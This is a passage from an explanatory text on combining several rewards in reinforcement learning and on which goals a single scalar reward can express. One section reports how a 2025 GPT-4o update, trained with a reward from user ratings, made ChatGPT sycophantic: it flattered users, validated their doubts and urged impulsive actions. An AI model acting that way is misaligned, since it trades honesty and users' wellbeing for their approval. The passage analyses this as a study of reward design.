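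In *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Quinton and Rey (2024) adjust each gradient just enough that a small step against it raises neither loss. This changes (4, 0) to (2, 2) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1). The average of the adjusted gradients is (1, 1.5), and a small step against it lowers both losses. They prove that the method reaches the Pareto front when the losses are smooth and convex and some further conditions hold.

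An ordinary step on 0.625 times the first loss plus 1.5 times the second would produce the same update. Jacobian descent therefore still uses a weighted sum at each step, but it recalculates the weights every time. The point it reaches on the front depends on where it starts and on whether the aggregator averages the adjusted gradients equally or according to the designer's preferences. It stops once it reaches the front, even if a tiny loss of speed would greatly improve safety.

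Quinton and Rey tested the method on small image datasets by treating the loss on each image as a separate objective. The method raised test accuracy from 68.5% to 73.0% on satellite photos, but changed it by less than half a percentage point on the other five datasets. These objectives conflict only moderately, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method handles aims that conflict more strongly, such as safety and speed.

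*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related method to language models. The method starts from a gradient weighted by the user's preferences and corrects it when objectives conflict. The correction could shift the model towards an objective the user cares little about, so the method limits it according to the user's weights. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) instead trains several networks, each for a different part of the Pareto front, and lets a person choose among them.

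**Constraints** turn some objectives into limits. The company might maximise speed subject to a safety score of at least 4, which would choose the balanced policy from the table. The usual way to train for this, called Lagrangian relaxation, puts a price λ on safety and maximises

speed + λ × (safety − 4)

The price rises while safety is below 4 and falls while it is above 4, but never below zero. The company doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, but it has to choose the limit. (Such limits can also breach the usual axioms of rational choice.)

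At any given moment, though, this method uses a weighted sum, so it has the same limitation. The fast policy wins if λ is below 1, and the cautious one wins if λ is above 1. λ would keep moving back and forth around 1, and the taxi would switch between the two extremes. If it drove cautiously 40% of the time, its average safety would be 4 and its average speed 6, which satisfies the limit on average but not on every trip. Liang and colleagues say constrained training is often unstable in practice, though their own experiments do not test it.

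**Mixing policies** lets users choose the weight of each reward after training and change it without retraining the network. Liang and colleagues train one policy for each reward, and another to produce answers that fail on at least one reward. All the policies share one network, which receives a different prefix for each. To generate a token, the program takes a weighted sum of the scores that the reward policies give each candidate token, then subtracts a multiple of the score from the policy trained to fail.

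Mixing policies this way is similar to mixing their rewards. The best policy for a reward r multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Multiplying two such policies adds their exponents, so weighting a policy has the same effect as weighting its reward. In theory, the mixture is therefore the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failing on any of them. In practice, the rewards interfere less during training, and users can adjust the trade-off later.

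On science questions, this method beat the best alternative by 17.8 points with the weakest model, but by only 0.6 with the strongest. Much of the larger gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of answers were correctly formatted with this method, compared with 26% for GDPO, the best alternative overall. Accuracy differed less, at 33% and 28%. The method also needs more memory and computation because it runs all the policies for each token.

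### Adding before normalising

GRPO normalises the total reward, so it can lose information about the separate rewards even if the designer has chosen good weights. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question, and each answer can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If the second answer earns both points instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. Training therefore reinforces the second answer equally whether it meets one aim or both.

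Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. In the first case, the reward that is the same for both answers contributes nothing, so the advantages are still −1 and 1. In the second, both rewards contribute, so the advantages are −2 and 2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues found that this method keeps many more combinations of rewards distinct than GRPO does.

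GDPO does not distinguish all combinations of rewards that have the same total. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 for one reward and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal, and they state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. But the first reward contributes 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes the opposite, so with equal weights the sum is zero for every answer. This may be the right result, since each answer met one of two equally important aims.

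Separate normalisation also stops a reward from dominating merely because its scale is larger, a benefit that *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) emphasises. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for using software tools correctly ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. If designers gave correctness a larger scale because it matters more, GDPO removes that priority, so they must restore it with explicit weights.

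In that experiment, a small model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8% over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. A simpler change, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, lets it distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

GDPO also did better than GRPO when researchers rewarded a model both for correct maths answers and for keeping its answers to at most 4,000 tokens, but the two aims still conflicted. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 63.7% of problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and exceeded the limit on 71.3% of its answers. After training with GDPO, it almost never exceeded the limit but solved only 56.9% of the problems, compared with 54.6% after training with GRPO.

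A model learns to give short answers more easily than correct ones, and one with 7 billion parameters soon earned nearly all of the length reward. Cutting the weight of that reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers put correctness first, which a smaller weight on length had not done. With GDPO, this rule raised the same model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

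### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem with combined rewards in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's underlying model, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw risks to mental health and a risk that people would become too emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

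OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day. It said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more detailed explanation on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

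An added reward can do this even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 5 and 9. With a weight of w on the ratings, the honest answer gets 8 + 5w and the flattering one 6 + 9w. The honest answer wins if w is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins if it is higher. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

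The ratings had some value because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also said that the update's newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory may have combined with the ratings to cause the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on these ratings, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

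OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the offline evaluations missed the problem. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none that explicitly covered sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off". However, users responded well to the new version in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, and OpenAI decided to release it. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because the tests and the reward both relied on users' immediate reactions.

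OpenAI planned to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model, and to add safeguards for honesty. It also acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit everyone, and pooled ratings have the same problem. A limit on sycophancy might have prevented the release, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy. An adjustable penalty or separate gradients would also have required this measurement.

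## Which goals a scalar reward can express

Even if a company could measure everything it cared about, it would still need a reward that ranks behaviour the way the company does. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that such a reward always exists. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates this idea to 2004 and quotes Sutton's claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. A scalar is a single number, and the expected sum is the average total reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if Sutton is right and intelligence is mainly the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

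Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what it means to express a goal. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, the designer can simply give the agent a point whenever it does what that policy would do. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. But the designer would already have to know the right action in every situation. Training also rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. Researchers studying the hypothesis therefore mostly ask whether a reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies.

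### Four axioms about gambles

An agent's actions have uncertain results, so ranking policies means ranking gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which the average value of a single number can represent such a ranking. Bowling and colleagues illustrate several of these conditions with fruit and chocolate.

The first two are completeness and transitivity, which the taxi company's ranking of trips also had to satisfy, but here they apply to gambles. Completeness means that someone can find an apple and a banana equally good but cannot decline to compare them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate must prefer apples to chocolate.

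Independence applies to gambles that share an outcome. Suppose someone who prefers apples to bananas must choose between two coins with the same odds. One gives an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires this person to choose the coin that gives the apple, whatever the odds, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

Continuity requires that if a punctual taxi trip is better than a late one, and a late one is better than a crash, then some gamble between a punctual trip and a crash is exactly as good as a trip that is certain to be late. The taxi company's formula implied a similar break-even point, because under it driving was better than staying parked only if the risk of a crash was below about 1 in 44.

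Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that better gambles have higher average utility. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the utility of any other outcome is its break-even point, the probability p at which it ties with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, if the company considers a trip that is sure to be late exactly as good as a punctual trip with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash, lateness has a utility of 0.999. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

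### From whole trips to single steps

The theorem gives a utility to each complete history, such as everything that happens on a trip. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A designer could always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history. But the same step might then earn different rewards depending on what came before it, and computing the reward could require remembering every earlier step.

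Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step. When γ is 1, there is a simple way to test for this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the taxi drives to the airport or the university, and a stop at a toll booth has to come before one of these trips. The company must not care which of them gets the toll booth.

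The reward follows if B is the empty history, with a utility of 0:

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The reward for a step is the utility of that step alone, and applying the formula to each later step produces a discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all five axioms. They have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

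This result is more general than the usual setup with one fixed γ because the discount can vary from step to step. For example, a γ of 0 ends an episode. The company's preferences also determine the discount. If one delivery is worth 10 points and two in a row are worth 19, then 10 + 10γ = 19, so γ is 0.9 after a delivery.

### Four goals that break the requirements

**Opposite actions.** Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a task in which an agent has to take opposite actions in two states. Suppose a taxi drives from the airport to the university and back, and can cross the river by the north or the south bridge each time. The company wants it to use a different bridge each way, in either order. If the reward depends only on the direction and the bridge, the return is a number for the way out plus a number for the way back. This means that

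(north, south) + (south, north) = (north, north) + (south, south)

because each side of the equation includes both bridges once in each direction. If the two desired round trips both earn the highest possible return, the other two must earn it as well.

The goal breaks the fifth axiom. Returning by the south bridge is better than returning by the north bridge if the taxi went out by the north bridge, but worse if it went out by the south. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink a preference but not to reverse it. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason.

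Sometimes a designer can accept a looser standard, in which the acceptable policies can earn different rewards as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. If the company objects only to using the south bridge both ways, it can give a point for each use of the north bridge. The three acceptable trips then earn 2, 1 and 1 points, and the unacceptable one earns 0. The looser standard doesn't help when the company wants each trip to use two different bridges.

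Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all of their settings, they found some sets that no reward could express, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Inexpressible goals therefore also arise outside hand-picked examples, but random sets of policies are a poor guide to how often real designers want one. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, though it needs a full model of the environment.

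Another of their counterexamples is less troubling. It requires a reward that ranks one policy above another when the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues point out that this breaks their assumption that a designer judges policies by the histories they produce, but none of the axioms. A designer seems to lose nothing by accepting that assumption.

Suppose a taxi's first trip earns 0 or 1 points with equal probability, and the taxi can then choose a second trip worth 0 or 1. The company wants steady income, so it scores a policy by its average return minus four times the variance. If the taxi always takes the better second trip, it earns 1 or 2 points in total. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the policy scores 0.5. If the taxi takes the better trip only after an unlucky first one, it always earns 1 point and the policy scores 1.

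The best choice therefore depends on the first trip. Bowling and colleagues, who use a similar example, trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by including the first result in the state. This produces the right policy here, but a variance penalty also breaks independence. Getting two points for certain scores 2, which beats the score of 1 for getting one point for certain. If each option instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by one point, the better option becomes an even gamble between 1 and 2 points, which scores only 0.5, while the other still scores 1.

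Giving the reward memory cannot remove this reversal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that, by the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, no objective can be equivalent both to an expected utility and to something other than an expected utility. A reward with memory can match a variance penalty in a particular environment, but not for all gambles.

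A hard constraint on an average breaks two axioms, and the three driving policies from the previous section are an example. The cautious policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the balanced one 4 and 4, and the fast one 0 and 10. The company wants the highest average speed with an average safety of at least 4, and it prefers any policy that meets this limit to any that doesn't.

It therefore prefers the balanced policy to the fast one. If a coin toss decides whether to replace each policy with the cautious one, the balanced mixture has a safety of 7 and a speed of 2, while the fast mixture has 5 for both. The fast mixture meets the limit and is quicker, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

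Continuity fails too. The balanced policy is better than the cautious one, which is better than the fast one, so continuity requires some mixture of balanced and fast driving to be exactly as good as cautious driving. No such mixture exists, because even the smallest chance of fast driving brings the average safety below 4, which makes the mixture worse than the cautious policy.

Suppose the company gives safety strict priority over punctuality and will not accept any additional risk of a crash, however small, to make a trip more punctual. Three numbers can represent the order of the outcomes, with a punctual trip best, a late trip second and a crash worst. But a punctual trip with any added chance of a crash is worse than a late trip with no chance of a crash. These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom but satisfy their other three axioms.

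In practice, a large crash penalty may be close enough to a strict priority on avoiding crashes. If any two available policies either have the same crash risk or differ by at least one in a million, and punctuality is worth at most 100 points, then any penalty above 100 million points ranks the policies as the strict priority would. In a new environment with smaller differences in risk, the same penalty could rank a riskier but more punctual policy higher.

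### Several rewards, caution about risk, and keeping options open

Abel and colleagues asked which goals a scalar reward cannot express in a given environment. Skalse and Abate instead studied three broad types of goal that designers often have.

The first type of task combines several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities between rewards, limits on a reward, counting how many targets a policy meets, and ranking policies by the lower of their average scores. The last rule violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good policies to be as good as either one. Suppose cautious driving scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, and fast driving scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed. Both have a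 lower score of 0, so the rule ranks them equally, but a coin toss between them averages 5 on both scores and ranks higher.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all follow the axioms and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Skalse and Abate's result concerns a complete ranking of policies, so it is compatible with the previous section's finding that weighted sums often lead to a good policy.

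Their second type is caution about risk. Many people would prefer $900,000 for certain to an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually explain this with a curved utility function, in which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If the utility of points is their square root, 5 points for certain are worth 2.24, and an even chance of 11 points is worth only 1.66.

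Unlike a variance penalty, this kind of caution satisfies the first four axioms, but a Markov reward usually can't express it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards have the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns rank all conceivable sequences of steps in the same order, then one return equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't rewrite the reward to turn the return into its square root, its logarithm or any of the other standard curves.

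There is an exception if the discount can vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose G points are worth 1 − 2^−G, so that each point is worth half as much as the one before. The designer can give a step that earns a point a reward of 1/2 and a discount of 1/2, and a step that earns nothing a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Two points are worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4, as the formula requires. A guaranteed point is worth 1/2, which is more than an even chance of three points or none, which is worth 7/16.

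The third type is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. The taxi company might similarly want its cars to stay within reach of a working charger, whether or not they use it. In a city it knows well, the company can list every combination of position and battery level from which a car could reach a charger, and penalise all others. But the list becomes wrong when a charger closes. Skalse and Abate prove that each single environment has a suitable reward, but that no ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

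They argue that this makes rewards unsatisfactory for such tasks, since reinforcement learning is meant to work in environments that the designer doesn't fully understand. The objection is weaker if the agent can observe the relevant facts. For example, if a car has a live map of working chargers, its reward could use that map. The objection is stronger for an instruction like "avoid irreversible damage", because nobody has a list of everything that is irreversible.

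### What memory can repair

The company can fix the bridge problem by recording in the state which bridge the taxi used on the way out. It can then give a point for coming back by the other one. A reward machine does this more generally. It has a finite set of memory states, moves between them as events occur, and can use a different reward function for each transition.

A risk-averse taxi needs a more detailed memory. If utility is the square root of total points, a trip worth 5 points adds 2.24 when the taxi has earned nothing, but only 1 when it already has 4 points, since √9 − √4 = 1. The state therefore has to include the total so far. If the taxi works indefinitely, that total can grow without limit, and no finite memory can store it exactly.

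A reward with memory works when the designer can score each complete trip and wants the highest average score. It doesn't work when the rule applies to the averages themselves, because the record of a single trip doesn't contain the average over all trips. For instance, such a reward can express the company's goal if the company scores each trip by the worse of its safety and its speed and then averages these scores, but not if the company takes the worse of average safety and average speed.

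| Goal | What it breaks | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| A different bridge each way | Temporal indifference | Yes, one fact is enough |
| Highest average square root of the return | Temporal indifference | Yes, with a running total |
| Low variance | Independence, temporal indifference | Only in particular environments |
| A limit on average safety | Independence, continuity | No |
| Strict priority for safety | Continuity | No |
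| Staying able to reach a charger | The assumption that only actual events count | No, but a map can |

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal, including Markov rewards, reward machines and logical formulas. It proves that reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. But a small change in a policy always has a small effect on a reward machine's score, so reward machines can't express goals where a small change makes the difference between success and failure. For example, a taxi that has to reach its depot eventually will do so if it turns towards the depot with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every opportunity, but never will if that probability is zero. A logical formula can express this sudden drop in the chance of success from 100% to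 0%.

Logical formulas can't express degrees of success, because each trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Subramani and colleagues found no method that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

Some common training objectives also fall outside the usual theory. Designers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities and not only on what happens, so it seems to conflict with the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying the axiom only to randomness in the environment, such as traffic, and not to the agent's own random choices. Such bonuses can then follow from the axioms.

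### Is scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can represent. The paper argues that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence.

Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues also argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of aims and different attitudes to risk. They consider methods for special cases, such as multiple objectives, less useful than a solution to the general problem, which would cover those cases too.

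In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree with Silver and colleagues about which problem is more general. They argue that it is the problem with many rewards, because a single reward is a list with only one entry. Lists can also support strict priorities and other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when its users change their priorities, whereas an agent that has only seen a total lacks the information about individual rewards.

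The point about adapting is good and doesn't depend on any axiom. The argument about generality is only partly right. A list of rewards doesn't determine what to do without a rule for choosing between them, and if that rule is a weighted sum, a scalar reward would have been enough. Bowling and colleagues accept that lists of rewards can express more goals than single rewards can, but note that the additional goals must break at least one of the five axioms. Silver and colleagues are right about attitudes to risk only if the reward can use memory or a varying discount, or if the attitude is risk neutrality.

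Animals have separate drives for food, water, safety and company, and Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no known chemical or brain region combines these drives into one universal reward. A brain region called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may represent different goals on a common scale, but their relative values change. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal.

Changing exchange rates are weak evidence against a scalar reward, because an animal's hunger is part of its state and a Markov reward can give more points for eating when the animal is hungry. The brain's many signals don't rule out representing the animal's preferences with a single number. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, and evolution produced animals with many drives. This supports the view that one number can be enough to produce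 intelligence, but not that the resulting intelligence will pursue that number.

In 2021, Vamplew and colleagues accepted that maximising a scalar reward could produce language, but argued that sophisticated uses of it, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust, were far more likely to come from an approach with several objectives. Chatbots have since become capable of tactful and persuasive writing through training on scalar losses and rewards, which counts against that prediction. However, most of what they know comes from imitating text by people with many aims, so their abilities don't clearly show what an agent would learn from reward alone.

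Their final argument is about safety. They find the pebble collector alarmingly similar to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system turns all available resources into paperclips. They recommend listing objectives such as safety separately, so that people can inspect the trade-offs, correct them after an accident and choose a different policy. Separate scores make mistakes easier to diagnose, but a list of rewards, like a single reward, leaves out the people who live near the pebble beach unless someone includes an objective for them.

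Silver and colleagues make the stronger case about abilities, since a great deal of intelligence can develop in response to a single number. But Vamplew and colleagues are more convincing about how to specify what people want, because even when a suitable scalar exists, designers usually find it easier to write down several measures and adjust the trade-off between them than to guess from the start how to combine them into one number.

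### Values that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Some philosophers believe that certain values, such as happiness and justice, have no common scale. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. Completeness requires that any two outcomes be ranked or judged equal, so a designer who writes a reward has to reject the idea that such things are incomparable.

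A scalar reward can represent two options as equally good, but not as incomparable. If the designer gives incomparable options the same reward, it treats them as equally good, which is a different judgment. Suppose the taxi company can't decide between a policy that saves passengers time and one that disturbs residents less. If it considered them exactly equal, it would prefer the first policy as soon as that policy became one second faster. If the company is still undecided after that improvement, it did not consider the two policies equal.

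Abel and colleagues add that independence rules out goals sensitive to risk, citing a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so these preferences break independence. Independence still allows some caution about risk, since the square root and other curved utilities satisfy it.

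One reply is that a rational goal should satisfy the axioms, so when people violate them, the problem may lie with the people. Bowling and colleagues take a version of this position. They accept that human behaviour often violates the axioms, but they distinguish the behaviour from the goals behind it, and they assume in their theorem that those goals can be stated rationally. Subramani and colleagues similarly suggest that if preferences ought to satisfy continuity and independence, some of the more expressive ways of stating a goal may add little.

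The reply is convincing for only some axioms. Circular preferences are hard to defend, because someone who has them might pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the original option and less money. There is also a good case for independence. In the constraint example, the company would choose the faster mixture before the coin toss, but would regret it if the coin then selected the fast policy, which breaks the limit on its own. Whether this is irrational depends on whether the limit was meant to apply before or after the toss.

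Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad, which reason doesn't clearly require. The case for completeness as a requirement of reason is even weaker, because an agent that has to do something may choose an option without having a reason to consider it better. The fifth axiom isn't a requirement of rationality in this sense at all, since an agent can rationally want to come home by a different bridge.

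A training program needs a score even when its designers have no settled preference, so somebody has to choose one. That is reasonable as long as they treat the score as a decision they can revise and don't mistake it for a measurement of an existing preference. An agent could also leave some decisions to people. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot flying into an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They would have the system ask a responsible person, or shut down safely if nobody is available. This works only if there is time, and there is none if the parrot is heading straight for the machinery.

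### Ordered rewards

A designer who rejects only continuity can replace the scalar reward with a list of numbers. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a ranking of gambles that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence still has an expected utility, but the utility may be such a list. To compare two lists, one looks at the first number in each and moves on to the next only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

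*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions made step by step. It shows that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of outcome so bad that any additional chance of it outweighs everything else, and preferences among the safe outcomes satisfy continuity. For the taxi, a crash has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe trip has the utility (0, v), where v is its value. The average of the first number is therefore minus the probability of a crash. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and has a crash risk of 2 in a million. Two others take 15 and 20 minutes, and each has a risk of 1 in a million. The 10-minute route is ruled out because its first number is lower. The other two tie on the first number, so the taxi compares the second and takes the 15-minute route.

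They also assume that past events don't change preferences about the future, which plays a role similar to the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues. If the rest of the trip has the utility (u₁, u₂), then adding a safe step with reward r at the beginning gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁) × r + γ × u₂)

The risk of a crash carries over unchanged. Since u₁ is minus that risk, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the trip is safe, and the reward for the step is weighted by that probability. With more than two priorities, the discount becomes a matrix that lets each priority affect the numbers for lower priorities but not those for higher ones.

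Shakerinava and colleagues prove that even without continuity, there is still a best policy that needs no memory, makes no random choices and is best from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. Hard constraints don't guarantee such a policy, and can require an agent to choose at random. The proof assumes that every number in the list has a discount below 1, but the formula for the taxi doesn't discount the risk of a crash, so the proof doesn't directly cover trips of unlimited length under that formula.

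Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that ordered rewards could help keep an AI system inside a restricted environment by putting containment first and usefulness second. They acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-off may be uncommon and are still difficult to train for, and that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Strict priority for safety would also keep the company's taxis parked whenever possible, because driving always carries some risk. Even among policies that do drive, estimates of crash risk will almost never be exactly equal, so punctuality would hardly ever matter. The company could treat all risks below some threshold as equally acceptable, but this turns the priority into a limit on an average, which breaks independence as well as continuity.

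## How much a model can learn from a single number

A model may learn very slowly even from a reward that ranks every policy correctly. A self-driving taxi that crashes after a 20-minute trip gets a large penalty, but the penalty doesn't show which of the taxi's thousands of steering and braking commands caused the crash. Information theory provides a way to measure how much a reward reveals.

### Counting bits

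Information is measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Learning that an event has happened gives −log₂ p bits, where p is how probable the event seemed beforehand, so the less likely it seemed, the more information it gives.

Suppose a model has to pick one of 100 answers that it considers equally likely, so its chance of being right is 0.01. A label shows it the right answer, which gives −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. A right-or-wrong reward also gives 6.6 bits if the model happens to be right, but only 0.014 bits if it is wrong, because that was almost certain anyway. The average is the entropy of the model's chance of being right:

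H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model answers correctly with probability p, the entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, rises to its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. This fits the behaviour of GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right.

Comparing the two formulas can mislead when the answers are not equally likely. The formula −log₂ p gives the label's information in one case, where the most likely answer turns out to be correct, while the entropy gives the reward's average over both cases. For a p of 0.9, the results are 0.15 and 0.47 bits, which wrongly suggests that the reward carries more information than the label. It can't, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether the model gave it.

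To compare labels and rewards fairly, we average over all possible labels. The image classifier from earlier gave its three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If those probabilities are accurate and the network picks its answer at random according to them, a label gives 1.16 bits on average and a reward gives 0.81. With only two classes the averages would be equal, because learning that one answer is wrong would reveal that the other is right.

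### Bits per token and per episode

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this kind of counting to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Singling out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11. For a model well into pretraining, it is about 3, because the context makes the next token fairly predictable. OpenAI's losses on its own code, 0.904 and 0.761, are lower still, at 1.3 and 1.1 bits per token.

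In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward gives the model at most 1 bit of information per episode, however long the episode is. Ord estimates that reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per problem, and that an agent might write a million on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. The model would then learn less than 1 bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, compared with 3 bits per token in pretraining. Ord expects this gap of 30,000 to 3 million times to grow as agents take on longer tasks.

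Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A reward for partial success can carry more than 1 bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

### Storing the signal in a small adapter

If rewards supply so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. It replaces each matrix of parameters W with

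W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows contains 16.8 million numbers. The smallest LoRA adapter for it, called rank 1, has one column in B and one row in A, or 8,192 numbers in total.

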